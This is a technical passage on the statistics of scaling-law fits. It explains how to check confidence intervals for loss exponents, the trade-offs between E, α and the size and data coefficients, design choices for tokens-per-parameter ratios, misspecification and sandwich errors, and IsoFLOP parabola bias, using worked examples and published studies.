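1. **See whether the interval contains the estimate.** Percentiles from properly converged refits nearly always do. The interval for the third Chinchilla method fails this check in the original paper's own table.

2. **Find out what the procedure held fixed.** *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports intervals for its prediction errors, based on resampling the held-out results 10,000 times without refitting the laws. It says openly that the intervals leave out uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting. McCourt and colleagues fixed *E* at 1.55 in all their fits and note that a different choice would mainly rescale the size coefficient. Their intervals for that coefficient are therefore conditional on the chosen *E*.

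3. **Compare the width with a similar study.** If one study has *n* runs and a standard error of SE₁, a study with a similar design and a standard error of SE₂ should have about n(SE₁/SE₂)² runs. An answer that is hundreds of times too large suggests a failed optimiser. An answer that is four or nine times too large could come from 80% or 90% subsamples.

4. **Refit the law to different parts of the data.** If the law is right, estimates from two separate halves should typically differ by about twice the full fit's standard error. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, the runs with smaller compute budgets give an exponent of 0.44 and the rest give 0.49. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 is unremarkable. By contrast, Sardana and colleagues got α = 0.08 from runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and 0.18 from all 47 of their runs, which went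 up to 10,000. Random subsamples would hardly reveal such a change, because nearly all of them span the full range. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the best-fit parameters for the Chinchilla data depended on which range they fitted, and they warn that their bootstrap intervals don't reflect this.

5. **Multiply the objective by 1,000 and refit.** The minimum stays where it was, so the estimates should too. If they move, the optimiser was stopping early. Starting several bootstrap refits from distant points is another quick test, since they should reach the same parameters as the warm starts.

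6. **Run the whole procedure on data with a known answer.** The analyst simulates losses from the fitted law at the original model sizes, adds realistic noise, calculates an interval exactly as the paper did, and repeats this 200 times. About 190 of the 200 intervals should contain the exponent used in the simulation if they are meant to be 95% intervals. The count varies by about three either way by chance, so 120 would be a clear failure. To catch errors from repeated checkpoints, the simulated noise has to be shared within each run, as it is in real training.

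## Why can an exponent stay uncertain when the curve fits well?

A correctly calculated interval can still be very wide, even when the residuals are no larger than seed noise. This happens when quite different parameter values give almost the same curve over the range of the data. Statisticians call such parameters weakly identified. In scaling laws, the usual example is the irreducible loss *E* and the exponent α, because a lower *E* with a smaller α gives much the same curve as a higher *E* with a larger α.

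### The trade-off between E and α

Suppose data are unlimited and the size part of the refitted Chinchilla law is exactly true, with E = 1.8172, A = 482 and α = 0.3478. Models with 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ parameters then have losses of 2.613, 2.174 and 1.978.

Now suppose an analyst wrongly fixes *E* at 1.7. Subtracting 1.7 from the losses of the smallest and largest models leaves 0.913 and 0.278. The sizes are two factors of ten apart, so the exponent that connects these values is

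$$\alpha = \frac{\log_{10}(0.913/0.278)}{2} = 0.26$$

A power law through both endpoints gives the geometric mean of their values, 0.503, at the middle size. The predicted loss is therefore 2.203, which is 0.029 too high.

Least squares spreads the misfit over all three sizes, which makes it harder to see. The fit gives α = 0.27 and misses the three losses by 0.004, 0.015 and 0.014. The table repeats the fit for other values of *E*. The last column gives the noise in each run at which a test at the 5% level, with one run per size, would miss the error half the time.

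| *E* fixed at | Best α | Largest residual | Noise that would hide the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| 1.7 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 1.75 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 1.8172 (true) | 0.35 | 0 | – |
| 1.85 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

With seed noise of 0.004, three runs would usually rule out *E* = 1.7. With noise of 0.01, the 95% interval for *E* would run from about 1.71 to 1.89, and the 95% interval for α from about 0.27 to 0.43. With noise of 0.05, the analyst would need about 22 runs at each size for a 50% chance of ruling out *E* = 1.7.

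Most of the uncertainty in α comes from not knowing *E*. With noise of 0.01, the standard error of α is 0.010 if *E* is known and 0.040 if the analyst has to estimate *E* too.

*Skaling* (2026) reports that *E* is also hard to estimate in real fits, because the other coefficients shift to offset it and a wide range of values fits almost equally well. For this reason, McCourt and colleagues fixed *E* at 1.55, the value their error-free runs favoured. Even for their largest models, with about 930 million parameters, the size term was about half as large as *E*. Fixing *E* at 1.85 instead gives a size exponent of about 0.3 for the error-free runs.

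Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed an algorithm that finds all the near-equal fits instead of only one. It divides the space of possible parameters into boxes and calculates the lowest misfit that any point in each box could have. It discards boxes where that value is too far above the best misfit found so far, splits the others, and repeats. On one synthetic data set, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible misfit gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a much lower loss that differed by a factor of 75.

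They also examined four real data sets. On these, the standard fitting procedure left the misfit 2% to 180% above its lowest possible value, so part of the spread they show for those data comes from poor optimisation. The 1% band is also not a confidence interval, and can be too narrow as well as too wide. For a least-squares fit to 30 runs, a 95% interval includes parameter values that raise the sum of squared residuals by up to 14%.

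### Data that grow in step with model size

The full Chinchilla law has a second trade-off, between its size term and its data term. Some laboratories train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, *k*. Substituting D = kN into the law gives

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B k^{-\beta} N^{-\beta}$$

If the two exponents are equal, this becomes

$$L = E + \left(A + B k^{-\alpha}\right) N^{-\alpha}$$

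The data then determine only the sum in brackets. For example, with both exponents at 0.35 and 20 tokens per parameter, A = 500 and B = 1,500 give the same losses as A = 1,000 and B = 73, for every model size. One run at another ratio would distinguish the two pairs. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the loss would be 0.52 above *E* with the first pair and 0.72 above with the second.

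Slightly unequal exponents do little to separate the size term from the data term. In the Chinchilla refit, the exponents are 0.3478 for size and 0.3658 for data. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the size term therefore changes relative to the data term by only 9% over a hundredfold range of model sizes.

In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem with a condition number, which is the curvature of the misfit in its steepest direction divided by the curvature in its flattest. A condition number of 100 means that the parameters are ten times as uncertain along the flattest direction as along the steepest. They prove that when all runs share one tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number for *A* and *B* grows as the gap between the exponents shrinks, in proportion to one over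 the gap squared. For the model sizes in their study, they calculate that the interval for *A* is about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

They also trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text, using two designs with similar numbers of runs. The first used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The second was a grid that crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, which makes the ratio vary from roughly 0.2 to 55. These are the Chinchilla coefficients they obtained for four of the collections:

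| Text | *A*, fixed ratios | *A*, grid | *B*, fixed ratios | *B*, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 4,260,000 | 239 | 29,900 | 50,200 |
| RedPajama | 187,000 | 119 | 26,800 | 50,200 |
| peS2o | 16,600 | 69 | 245,000 | 27,300,000 |
| C4 | 48 | 83 | 35,900,000 | 38,200 |

The grid coefficients are not reliable either. The grid gives the same *B* for Wikipedia and RedPajama to three digits, which suggests that the curve-fitting program left *B* at its starting value. Kricheli and colleagues report that this happened to coefficients in their fits of two other laws.

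Such large differences in the coefficients can hide very similar predictions. The study repeated the Wikipedia runs at lower numerical precision, and there *B* was 2,366 for the fixed ratios and 482,000 for the grid. For a model with 20 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the two fits give:

| Design | *E* | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratios | 0 | 4.19 | 1.73 | 5.92 |
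| Grid | 0.76 | 4.14 | 0.95 | 5.85 |

The predictions differ by about 1%, although the values of *B* differ 200-fold. The fits differ mainly in how they divide the loss into its three parts. Limited data accounts for 29% of the reducible loss in the fit to the fixed-ratio runs and 19% in the fit to the grid. Kricheli and colleagues warn against attributing loss this way unless the runs vary model size and data separately.

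The recommended model size can change too. In the original Wikipedia runs, the best size grows as C^0.36 with the fixed ratios and as C^0.68 with the grid. With ten times the compute, the best model would be either 2.3 or 4.8 times as large. Neither answer is trustworthy, since the grid fit put *E* at zero, the lowest value allowed, even though text is never fully predictable.

### Choosing the ratios

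Kricheli and colleagues recommend training at two widely separated ratios, with half the runs at each and the model sizes evenly spaced on a log scale. They also give a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β. To keep the condition number for *A* and *B* below about 100, the ratios should satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(k^{-\beta}\right) \ge \frac{\left(1+\mathrm{mean}\left(k^{-2\beta}\right)\right)^2}{100}$$

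With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 pass the test because the left side, 0.0151, is greater than the right side, 0.0123. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail because the left side is only 0.0061 and the right side is 0.0128. However, the test is approximate. For the ten model sizes in the study, ratios of 20 and 100 give an exact condition number of 80, which is acceptable. The study therefore advises calculating the exact condition number before training.

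The condition number also depends on units, so counting tokens in billions would change it without changing what the data determine. Measuring how much wider the interval for *A* becomes when *B* is unknown avoids this problem. The values below assume that both exponents are known to be 0.28 and that the model sizes are the same for every ratio.

| Tokens per parameter | Widening of the interval for *A* |
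|---|---|
| 20 only | Unlimited |
| 12 ratios from 1 to 5 | 7.7 times |
| 20 and 100 | 4.6 times |
| 20 and 400 | 2.7 times |

The spread of the ratios matters more than their number. Kricheli and colleagues applied their test to 24 published designs, and 11 passed. The original Chinchilla runs pass easily because their ratios range from 0.04 to 341. Most of the 13 failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, which the researchers take to mean that the split between size and data is weakly determined, not that the fit is unusable.

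The evidence for the recommendation is incomplete. The study's grid predicted held-out runs better than the fixed ratios in most comparisons, but Kricheli and colleagues did not train models with the two-ratio design they recommend. Passing their test also gives no information about *E* or the exponents.

### Exponents bounded only between 0 and 2.5

More flexible laws have more parameters that can trade off. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law for models that see the same data repeatedly:

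$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{c_1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{c_2}{T^{\beta}} + c_3\frac{N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

*L₀* is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, *D* is the amount of distinct data, and *T* is the total amount seen, including repeats. The last term represents overfitting, which is worse for large models with little data. Bryant and Liu fitted this law to the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs and to their own small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The table gives their estimates with 95% bootstrap intervals.

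| Exponent | Chinchilla runs | Digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.402 (0.319 to 0.436) | 1.448 (1.383 to 1.489) |
| β | 1.295 (0.112 to 5.112) | 1.226 (1.106 to 1.736) |
| γ | 0.013 (0.000 to 2.498) | 0.109 (0.107 to 0.111) |
| δ | 0.182 (0.081 to 5.100) | 0.584 (0.579 to 0.588) |

The Chinchilla models trained on each token once, so *T* equals *D*. With γ near zero, the last two terms are both powers of *D*, and the fit can't separate the effect of training for too short a time from the effect of overfitting. The law still predicts the held-out Chinchilla runs with the most compute better than the Chinchilla formula does.

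For the digit networks, Bryant and Liu varied *N*, *D* and *T* separately, and the intervals for the same exponents are narrow. They are probably too narrow, because the bootstrap treated checkpoints from the same run as separate observations. But that is unlikely to explain why the interval for γ is over 600 times wider for the Chinchilla runs.

Bryant and Liu consider *E* the hardest parameter to identify, because estimating it requires large models trained for a long time on plenty of data. Their fit to another set of 238 language models, none larger than about 900 million parameters, gives intervals of 0 to 2.17 for *E* and 0.11 to 0.33 for α.

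### Why A and B can be uncertain when a is not

*A* is the size term for a model with one parameter, far smaller than any real model. In the Chinchilla refit, the standard error of α is 0.02. If α rises by that much, *A* must rise by a factor of 10^(9×0.02), or about 1.5, to keep the size term at 1 billion parameters the same. A small uncertainty in the exponent therefore becomes a large one in the coefficient. In the refit, the standard errors are 26% of the estimate for *A* and 62% for *B*, but only 3.5% for *a*.

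The exponent for the best model size, a = β/(α+β), doesn't contain *A* or *B*. It also stays the same if α and β rise or fall by the same percentage, so part of the uncertainty about *E* can cancel out. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the law to all 245 Chinchilla runs, *B* was 3% higher than in the earlier refit to 240 runs, but *a* differed by only about 0.001.

This protection fails when only one exponent moves, as the size exponent does when McCourt and colleagues change the assumed *E*.

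Data can also determine a combination of coefficients well while leaving each one uncertain. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits a Chinchilla law for each of several training algorithms. For each algorithm, the plausible pairs of *A* and α lie along a curve on which A/N^α is constant, and the same pattern holds for *B* and β. The data therefore determine the size and data terms for typical runs better than they determine the exponents. The paper concludes that comparing algorithms by their exponents is unreliable because small changes in the data can change the result significantly.

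### What improves the estimate, and what improves only its presentation

**Reporting the correlations.** In the three-size example with noise of 0.01, *A* and α have a correlation of 0.9996. A reader who had only the separate standard errors and treated the fitted parameters as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.39 for the predicted loss at 1 billion parameters, when the correct value is 0.01. Publishing the covariance matrix or the bootstrap refits lets readers avoid this mistake, although it doesn't make any fitted parameter more certain.

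McCourt and colleagues added a curvature coefficient to the scaling law, and their plots show that it is almost uncorrelated with the other fitted parameters, which makes it easier to interpret. But they held *E* fixed, so the plots can't show whether the coefficient is correlated with *E*, which also affects the curvature on a log-log plot.

**Centring the variables.** Instead of *A*, an analyst can report the size term at a typical model size *N₀*:

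$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = A_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad A_0 = \frac{A}{N_0^{\alpha}}$$

In the three-size example, with *N₀* set to 1 billion, one standard error is a factor of 2 for *A* but only 15% for *A₀*. The standard error of α is 0.040 either way, and all the predictions are the same. The remaining uncertainty in *A₀* comes from *E*, which centring doesn't affect.

Bryant and Liu centre their variables to make the fitting more stable. For the Chinchilla runs, their centred size coefficient is 0.050, with an interval of 0.042 to 0.092. Undoing the centring would multiply it by about 700 to 7,900, depending on the exponent α.

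For any given α and β, the Chinchilla law is linear in *E*, *A* and *B*, so a program can calculate their best values exactly and search only over the two exponents. In an example in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), this reduces the condition number of the search from about 300 billion to 11. The optimiser is then much less likely to stop early and return a poor fit. However, the best-fitting values are the same as before, and a correctly calculated confidence interval is just as wide.

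The table of α and misfit for different values of *E* is a simple version of the profile used to compute a profile likelihood interval. A nearly flat profile means the parameter is weakly identified. Plotting the profile makes this easier to see but adds no information about the parameter.

When every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, Kricheli and colleagues recommend fitting only *E*, one exponent and the combined coefficient. This avoids reporting separate effects for model size and data when the runs can't distinguish them. If the true exponents for size and data differ, the single exponent is only an approximation.

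**A wider design.** This does improve the estimate. With three model sizes starting at 10⁸ parameters and noise of 0.01, the standard error of α depends on the range of sizes as follows:

| Largest model | Standard error of α |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ parameters | 0.10 |
| 10¹⁰ parameters | 0.040 |
| 10¹² parameters | 0.027 |

Larger models help because their losses are closer to *E*. Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters helps separate the size term from the data term. Repeating runs with different seeds also narrows the intervals. Quadrupling the runs at the first design's three sizes would lower the standard error from 0.10 to 0.05, which is still larger than the second design's standard error with one run per size.

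## What does an interval cover when the functional form is wrong?

More runs and a wider design make the estimate of an exponent more precise, but they can't correct a wrong formula. If loss doesn't follow the Chinchilla law, there is no true α for the interval to cover. The estimate of α still converges to a fixed value as runs accumulate, and a good interval covers that value instead.

### The best wrong curve

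In the earlier example, a straight line fitted to the exact squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 has a slope of 4. If each value also had some noise and we measured it repeatedly at the same five dates, the slope estimates would still average 4, although the process has no fixed slope. Statisticians call 4 the pseudo-true value of the slope, meaning the value that a wrong model's estimate converges to with unlimited data from the same design.

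The econometrician Halbert White analysed this situation for maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. The standard reference is White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. According to White, the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, but the standard tests, including the likelihood-ratio test, are then invalid. A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), derives the limit in a few lines. If the data come from a distribution *g* and the model assumes a distribution *f* with parameter θ, the average log-likelihood approaches

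$$E_g[\log f(X|\theta)] = E_g[\log g(X)] - D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(g/f) over data from *g*. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so the most likely θ is the one that minimizes the divergence. When the model assumes normal errors with a constant spread, this θ gives the curve with the smallest mean squared distance from the truth over the design.

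The pseudo-true value therefore depends on where the observations lie. A line fitted to the first three squares has a slope of 2, and one fitted to the last three has a slope of 6. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that this happens if and only if the true relation is curved. Two studies can then fit the same formula to the same process and get different answers, each correct for its own range. METR's doubling times for data since 2019, 2023 and 2024 may be an example, because the average pace of a trend that isn't a steady exponential depends on the window. Buja and colleagues also point out that a wrong curve is harder to detect over a narrow range, where almost any smooth curve fits.

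The fitted value of β also depends on how the analyst measures error. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* fits the Chinchilla law to 217 of the reconstructed runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP. β is 0.459 when the fit minimises squared errors in the loss, 0.443 for squared errors in its logarithm, and 0.408 for a Huber loss. If the formula and the error assumptions were right, all three estimates would converge to the same value as the number of runs grew. With only 217 runs, noise could explain some of the gap.

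### Sandwich standard errors

The usual standard error pools all the squared residuals into one estimate of the noise and assumes that it applies everywhere. A sandwich standard error keeps each squared residual at its own point and gives more weight to points that have more influence on the estimate. For the slope of a line, it is

$$SE_{\text{sandwich}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2\, r_i^2}}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

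where *rᵢ* is the residual at date *tᵢ*. For several parameters, with *J* the matrix of derivatives from the curvature method, the variance is

$$(J^TJ)^{-1}\left(\sum_i r_i^2\, J_i J_i^T\right)(J^TJ)^{-1}$$

where *Jᵢ* is the column of derivatives for run *i*. The name comes from the two identical outer factors, the bread, around the middle one, the meat. (For a curve that isn't linear in its parameters, such as a scaling law, the exact bread also includes the second derivatives of the curve, which matter when the curve is wrong.)

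For the squares, the residuals are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and the dates lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years from their mean. The sum under the root is 16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 16 = 34, so the sandwich standard error is √34/10, or 0.58. The usual formula gives 0.68. The sandwich standard error can also be larger than the usual one, and the difference can be large. In a regression on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, Buja and colleagues found sandwich standard errors between 0.58 and 1.84 times the usual ones. One slope was 2.8 standard errors above zero by the usual formula and 1.5 by the sandwich formula.

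Resampling whole runs estimates the same variance, and Buja and colleagues show that the sandwich is a limiting case of this bootstrap. Resampling the residuals and attaching them to arbitrary points doesn't work, because it treats the curve's misfit as noise that could have occurred anywhere. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (2016) extends the theory from straight lines to general types of regression. All of these results require independent observations and large samples, so they are useful for 240 training runs but not for six METR models.

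The squares have no noise, so measuring them again at the same five dates would give a slope of exactly 4 every time. The slope still has a standard error because the sandwich formula assumes that a repeat of the study would also draw new dates, which would change the slope of the best line. Random draws are a poor description of how a laboratory chooses its model sizes. *Inference for Misspecified Models With Fixed Regressors* (Abadie, Imbens and Zheng, 2014) takes the best approximation at the sizes actually used as the target. It finds that the variance around this target is generally smaller than the sandwich formula gives, so the sandwich interval tends to be too wide for most scaling studies.

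Neither the usual nor the robust standard errors change the estimate. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* notes that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the robust ones add little. King and Roberts (2015) argue in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* that if the two kinds differ a lot, it is very optimistic to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. They would treat a large gap as a reason to change the model. But a small gap doesn't prove that the curve is right, because the usual standard errors remain valid for some wrong curves.

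### Why more data can make coverage worse

Suppose that the pseudo-true α for some design is 0.02 away from the true exponent. With a bias of *b*, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value with probability

$$\Phi\left(1.96 - \frac{b}{SE}\right) - \Phi\left(-1.96 - \frac{b}{SE}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The refit of the Chinchilla law had a standard error of 0.02 for α from 240 runs, and quadrupling the runs halves it.

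| Runs | Standard error | Intervals containing the pseudo-true value | Intervals containing the true exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.04 | 95% | 92% |
| 240 | 0.02 | 95% | 83% |
| 960 | 0.01 | 95% | 48% |
| 3,840 | 0.005 | 95% | 2% |

With 60 runs, the interval is so wide that the bias hardly matters. With 3,840 runs, the interval is a precise estimate of the pseudo-true value but almost never contains the true exponent, even though the point estimate is no worse than it was with 60 runs.

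An analyst who can argue that the bias is at most 0.02 can widen the interval to allow for it. To contain the true exponent at least 95% of the time, the interval has to extend 0.053 on either side of the estimate with 240 runs, 0.036 with 960 and 0.028 with 3,840. More runs can't bring that distance below 0.02. The standard error doesn't measure bias, so the analyst has to find the bound another way, for example by trying rival formulas.

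### Parabolas fitted to IsoFLOP curves

The 0.02 above is invented, but the widely used IsoFLOP method from the Chinchilla paper has a bias that anyone can calculate. The method estimates the best model size for each compute budget by fitting a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, from March 2026, tests the method on noise-free losses generated from the Chinchilla formula and finds that it still gets the best size wrong.

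An IsoFLOP curve isn't a parabola. Under the Chinchilla law, a model *x* times the best size for its budget has a reducible loss proportional to

$$\frac{x^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} + \frac{x^{\beta}}{\beta}$$

If α = β, halving the size costs as much as doubling it, and the parabola's lowest point is in the right place. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster towards small models, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies at too large a model. Expanding the curve to third order gives a rule for 15 sizes spaced evenly on a log scale from 1/k to *k* times the best one:

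$$\ln\frac{\hat N}{N_{opt}} \approx 0.11\,(\alpha-\beta)\,(\ln k)^2$$

The paper's simulations match this. The table shows how far the predicted number of training tokens falls short, first with the exponents printed in the Chinchilla paper and then with very unequal exponents.

| Range of sizes around the best one | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| Half to double | 0.3% | 1.7% |
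| One sixteenth to 16 times | 5.1% | 23% |

The error is the same percentage at every budget, so it changes the coefficient but not the exponent *a*. For the refitted Chinchilla exponents, which are nearly equal, the rule gives an error of only 1.5% even over the wide range.

A second bias comes from centring the grid of sizes in the wrong place, which can easily happen because nobody knows the best size before the experiment. Suppose both exponents are 0.31 and every grid is centred on three times the best number of tokens. With a narrow grid, the fitted optimum is about 4% too high at every budget, and *a* is again unaffected. A wider grid reduces this bias, although it made the first one worse. If the centre instead drifts from the best number of tokens at 10¹⁷ FLOP to three times that number at 10²¹, the error no longer cancels, and the exponent for the best amount of data comes out at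 about 0.504 instead of 0.500. The difference is small, but the resulting prediction error grows with distance from the data. When the two biases combine on the very unequal exponents, the predicted token count at 10²⁴ FLOP can be up to 35% too high.

The paper estimates the practical effect using IsoFLOP points read off a published figure for Llama 3, Meta's family of language models. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the parabolas give an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the five-parameter law does. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas wastes 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

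The shape of the curve explains only part of this. The exponents for Llama 3 are almost equal, and the waste is only 0.2% in a simulation with those exponents and a threefold drift. Most of the gap disappeared when the paper removed points far from the centre and budgets whose curves were nearly flat, so the real experiment's design seems to matter more than either textbook bias. The waste is larger, at 8% and 10%, in simulations of two models that handle audio or images as well as text, where the exponents differ more.

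The proposed replacement is the fit described earlier that searches only over α and β, which the paper calls variable projection with non-negative least squares (VPNLS). On noise-free data it recovers all five parameters almost perfectly. A harder test used the very unequal exponents, drifting centres and added noise, with 9,216 simulated data sets per method. These are the largest errors in *a*, whose true value was 0.25:

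| Method | Largest error in *a* |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| Five-parameter fit from one random start | 296% |
| Five-parameter fit as in the Chinchilla paper, from a grid of starts | 44% |
| VPNLS | 34% |

The last two methods had about the same typical accuracy, so the main gain is avoiding rare, very large errors. The parabolas have no bias when the exponents are equal and the grids are perfectly centred, but even then their estimates had about eight times the variance of those from the direct fits.

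All these tests generate the data from the Chinchilla formula, which favors methods that fit that formula. The paper acknowledges that it assumes the formula is correct. If it isn't, VPNLS converges just as reliably to its own pseudo-true value. The fits to the 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOP give *a* between 0.557 and 0.567, compared with 0.513 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which included larger budgets. Dropping the most informative runs would move the estimate somewhat even if the formula were exact, but a slightly wrong formula would also produce a gap of that size.

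### The same curve under different training recipes

A fit can also describe its own runs correctly and still give the wrong answer about training in general, because the runs share a flaw. This was behind the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as C^0.88, or C^0.73 after an adjustment. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5. They suspected that the earlier study had gone wrong by not matching its learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.)

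In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs of models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's setup and changed one part after another. The last column shows the model size each fit predicts for Chinchilla's budget.

| Setup | *a* (95% interval) | Predicted best size |
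|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 3 trillion |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 183 billion |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 77 billion |

The intervals for the shorter warmup and the matched decay touch at 0.59, but no others touch or overlap, and R-squared is at least 0.993 in every row. Each interval covers the exponent for its own setup. The interval of 0.56 to 0.59 can't account for the effect of tuning, because it comes from runs with decay but no tuning. On a second data set, the last two intervals were wider and touched at 0.54.

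The flaws changed the exponent because they affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer undercounts compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup, when the learning rate rises gradually, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run. At small budgets that was longer than the best training run would have been, so small models needed extra tokens to get past it. With a fixed batch size, the best small models also trained for only a few hundred steps. A flaw that shifted the best model size by the same factor at every budget would not have changed *a*, just as a grid that is always off-centre by the same amount does not change it.

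Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation accounts for little of the disagreement. Matching the decay lowered *a* only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final setup agrees with Chinchilla without any decay. Pearce and Song, also in 2024, offered a different explanation for the accounting part, attributing much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors.

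### How much the parameter counts matter

A miscounted layer can move *a* by 0.13, so ambiguity in the Chinchilla paper's own parameter counts could also affect its fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the counts in that paper's table differ from those given by a standard formula for the same architectures, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula matches 44 of the 50 counts. Refitting the law with each of the three sets of counts changed none of its five parameters significantly, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter.

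The likely reason is that the three sets differ by roughly the same percentage for every model. Multiplying every *N* by 1.074 leaves α unchanged and multiplies *A* by 1.074^0.35, an increase of about 2.5%. The study then deliberately distorted the counts to find out which errors would matter.

| Distortion | Effect on the fit | Effect on the best tokens-per-parameter ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every count by a constant | *A* changes, α barely does | Shifts by a constant factor |
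| Add up to 40 million parameters, or subtract them | α ranges from 0.20 to 0.48 | Rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch or compress the counts on a log scale by a factor *s* | α is divided by *s* | Falls or rises with compute |
| Add random errors | Wider intervals, slightly lower α | Higher and much less certain |

Adding a constant to the parameter count gives the clearest example of a pseudo-true value. If the loss follows a power law in the true count *N* but the analyst uses N + c, the relation is no longer a power law, and its local exponent is α(N + c)/N. With *c* at 40 million, that is almost twice α for the smallest Chinchilla model, which has 42 million parameters, but only 4% above α at 1 billion. The fit gives a single exponent in between, and its value depends on how many small models the design contains. With β at 0.37, varying α over the range in the table would move *a*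 from 0.65 to 0.43.

Adding or subtracting 40 million parameters is extreme for models this small, so the study's conclusion that the Chinchilla results withstand sizable errors is fair. But the type of error matters more than its size. A 15% error in every parameter count has almost no effect, while omitting a component that accounts for most of the parameters only in small models can change the recommended split of compute between model size and data.

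### When the best wrong curve is good enough

A wrong functional form is often good enough for interpolation. The parabola fitted in an earlier section to five losses between 100 million and 10 billion parameters has the wrong shape and an absurd minimum, but it is within about 0.01 of the true loss at all five sizes. A laboratory could use it to estimate the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model.

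Choosing a model size near the tested budgets is even more forgiving, because an IsoFLOP curve is flat around its lowest point. Under the Chinchilla law, a model whose size is wrong by a factor of *x* wastes roughly this share of its compute:

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,(\ln x)^2$$

With the refitted exponents, a 5% error in model size wastes about 0.1% of the training compute, a 20% error wastes about 1%, and an error of a factor of two wastes about a sixth. The parabola method's bias from asymmetry is therefore harmless for most text models, even though a large enough experiment would reject its estimates with a tiny p-value.

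An interval for the pseudo-true value is not enough to test a claim about the exponent itself. Suppose a theory predicts α from the statistics of language. The interval can exclude the prediction when the theory is right, or include it when the theory is wrong, even though 95% of such intervals would contain the pseudo-true value. A laboratory testing the theory would have to show that the estimate changes little when it varies the range of sizes, the formula and the training recipe.

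Comparing exponents between architectures has the same problem. Berk and colleagues describe a study in which income depends on education in the same curved way for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted to each group have different slopes, so an analyst might conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. An analyst can make the same mistake in a scaling study if one architecture's runs are smaller than the other's. In the earlier example of a power law fitted without *E*, the exponent halved from one range of sizes to the next, although the same law generated the data in both. Training both architectures at the same sizes removes this particular artefact, and adds no expense if the laboratory plans for it in advance.

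## Do the intervals hold beyond the fitted range?

A curve of the wrong shape can be harmless within the range of the data, but most people who fit these curves want to predict a value outside it, such as the loss of a model ten times larger or the time horizon of next year's best system. The confidence interval for a slope or an exponent doesn't give a range for that value.

### The slope, the line and the next model

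An analyst can calculate three intervals from one fitted line: for its slope, for its height at a future date *t₀*, and for a single new model released on that date. The interval for a new model is called a prediction interval. With σ̂ for the scatter around the line and *S* for the sum of squared deviations of the dates from their mean, the standard errors are

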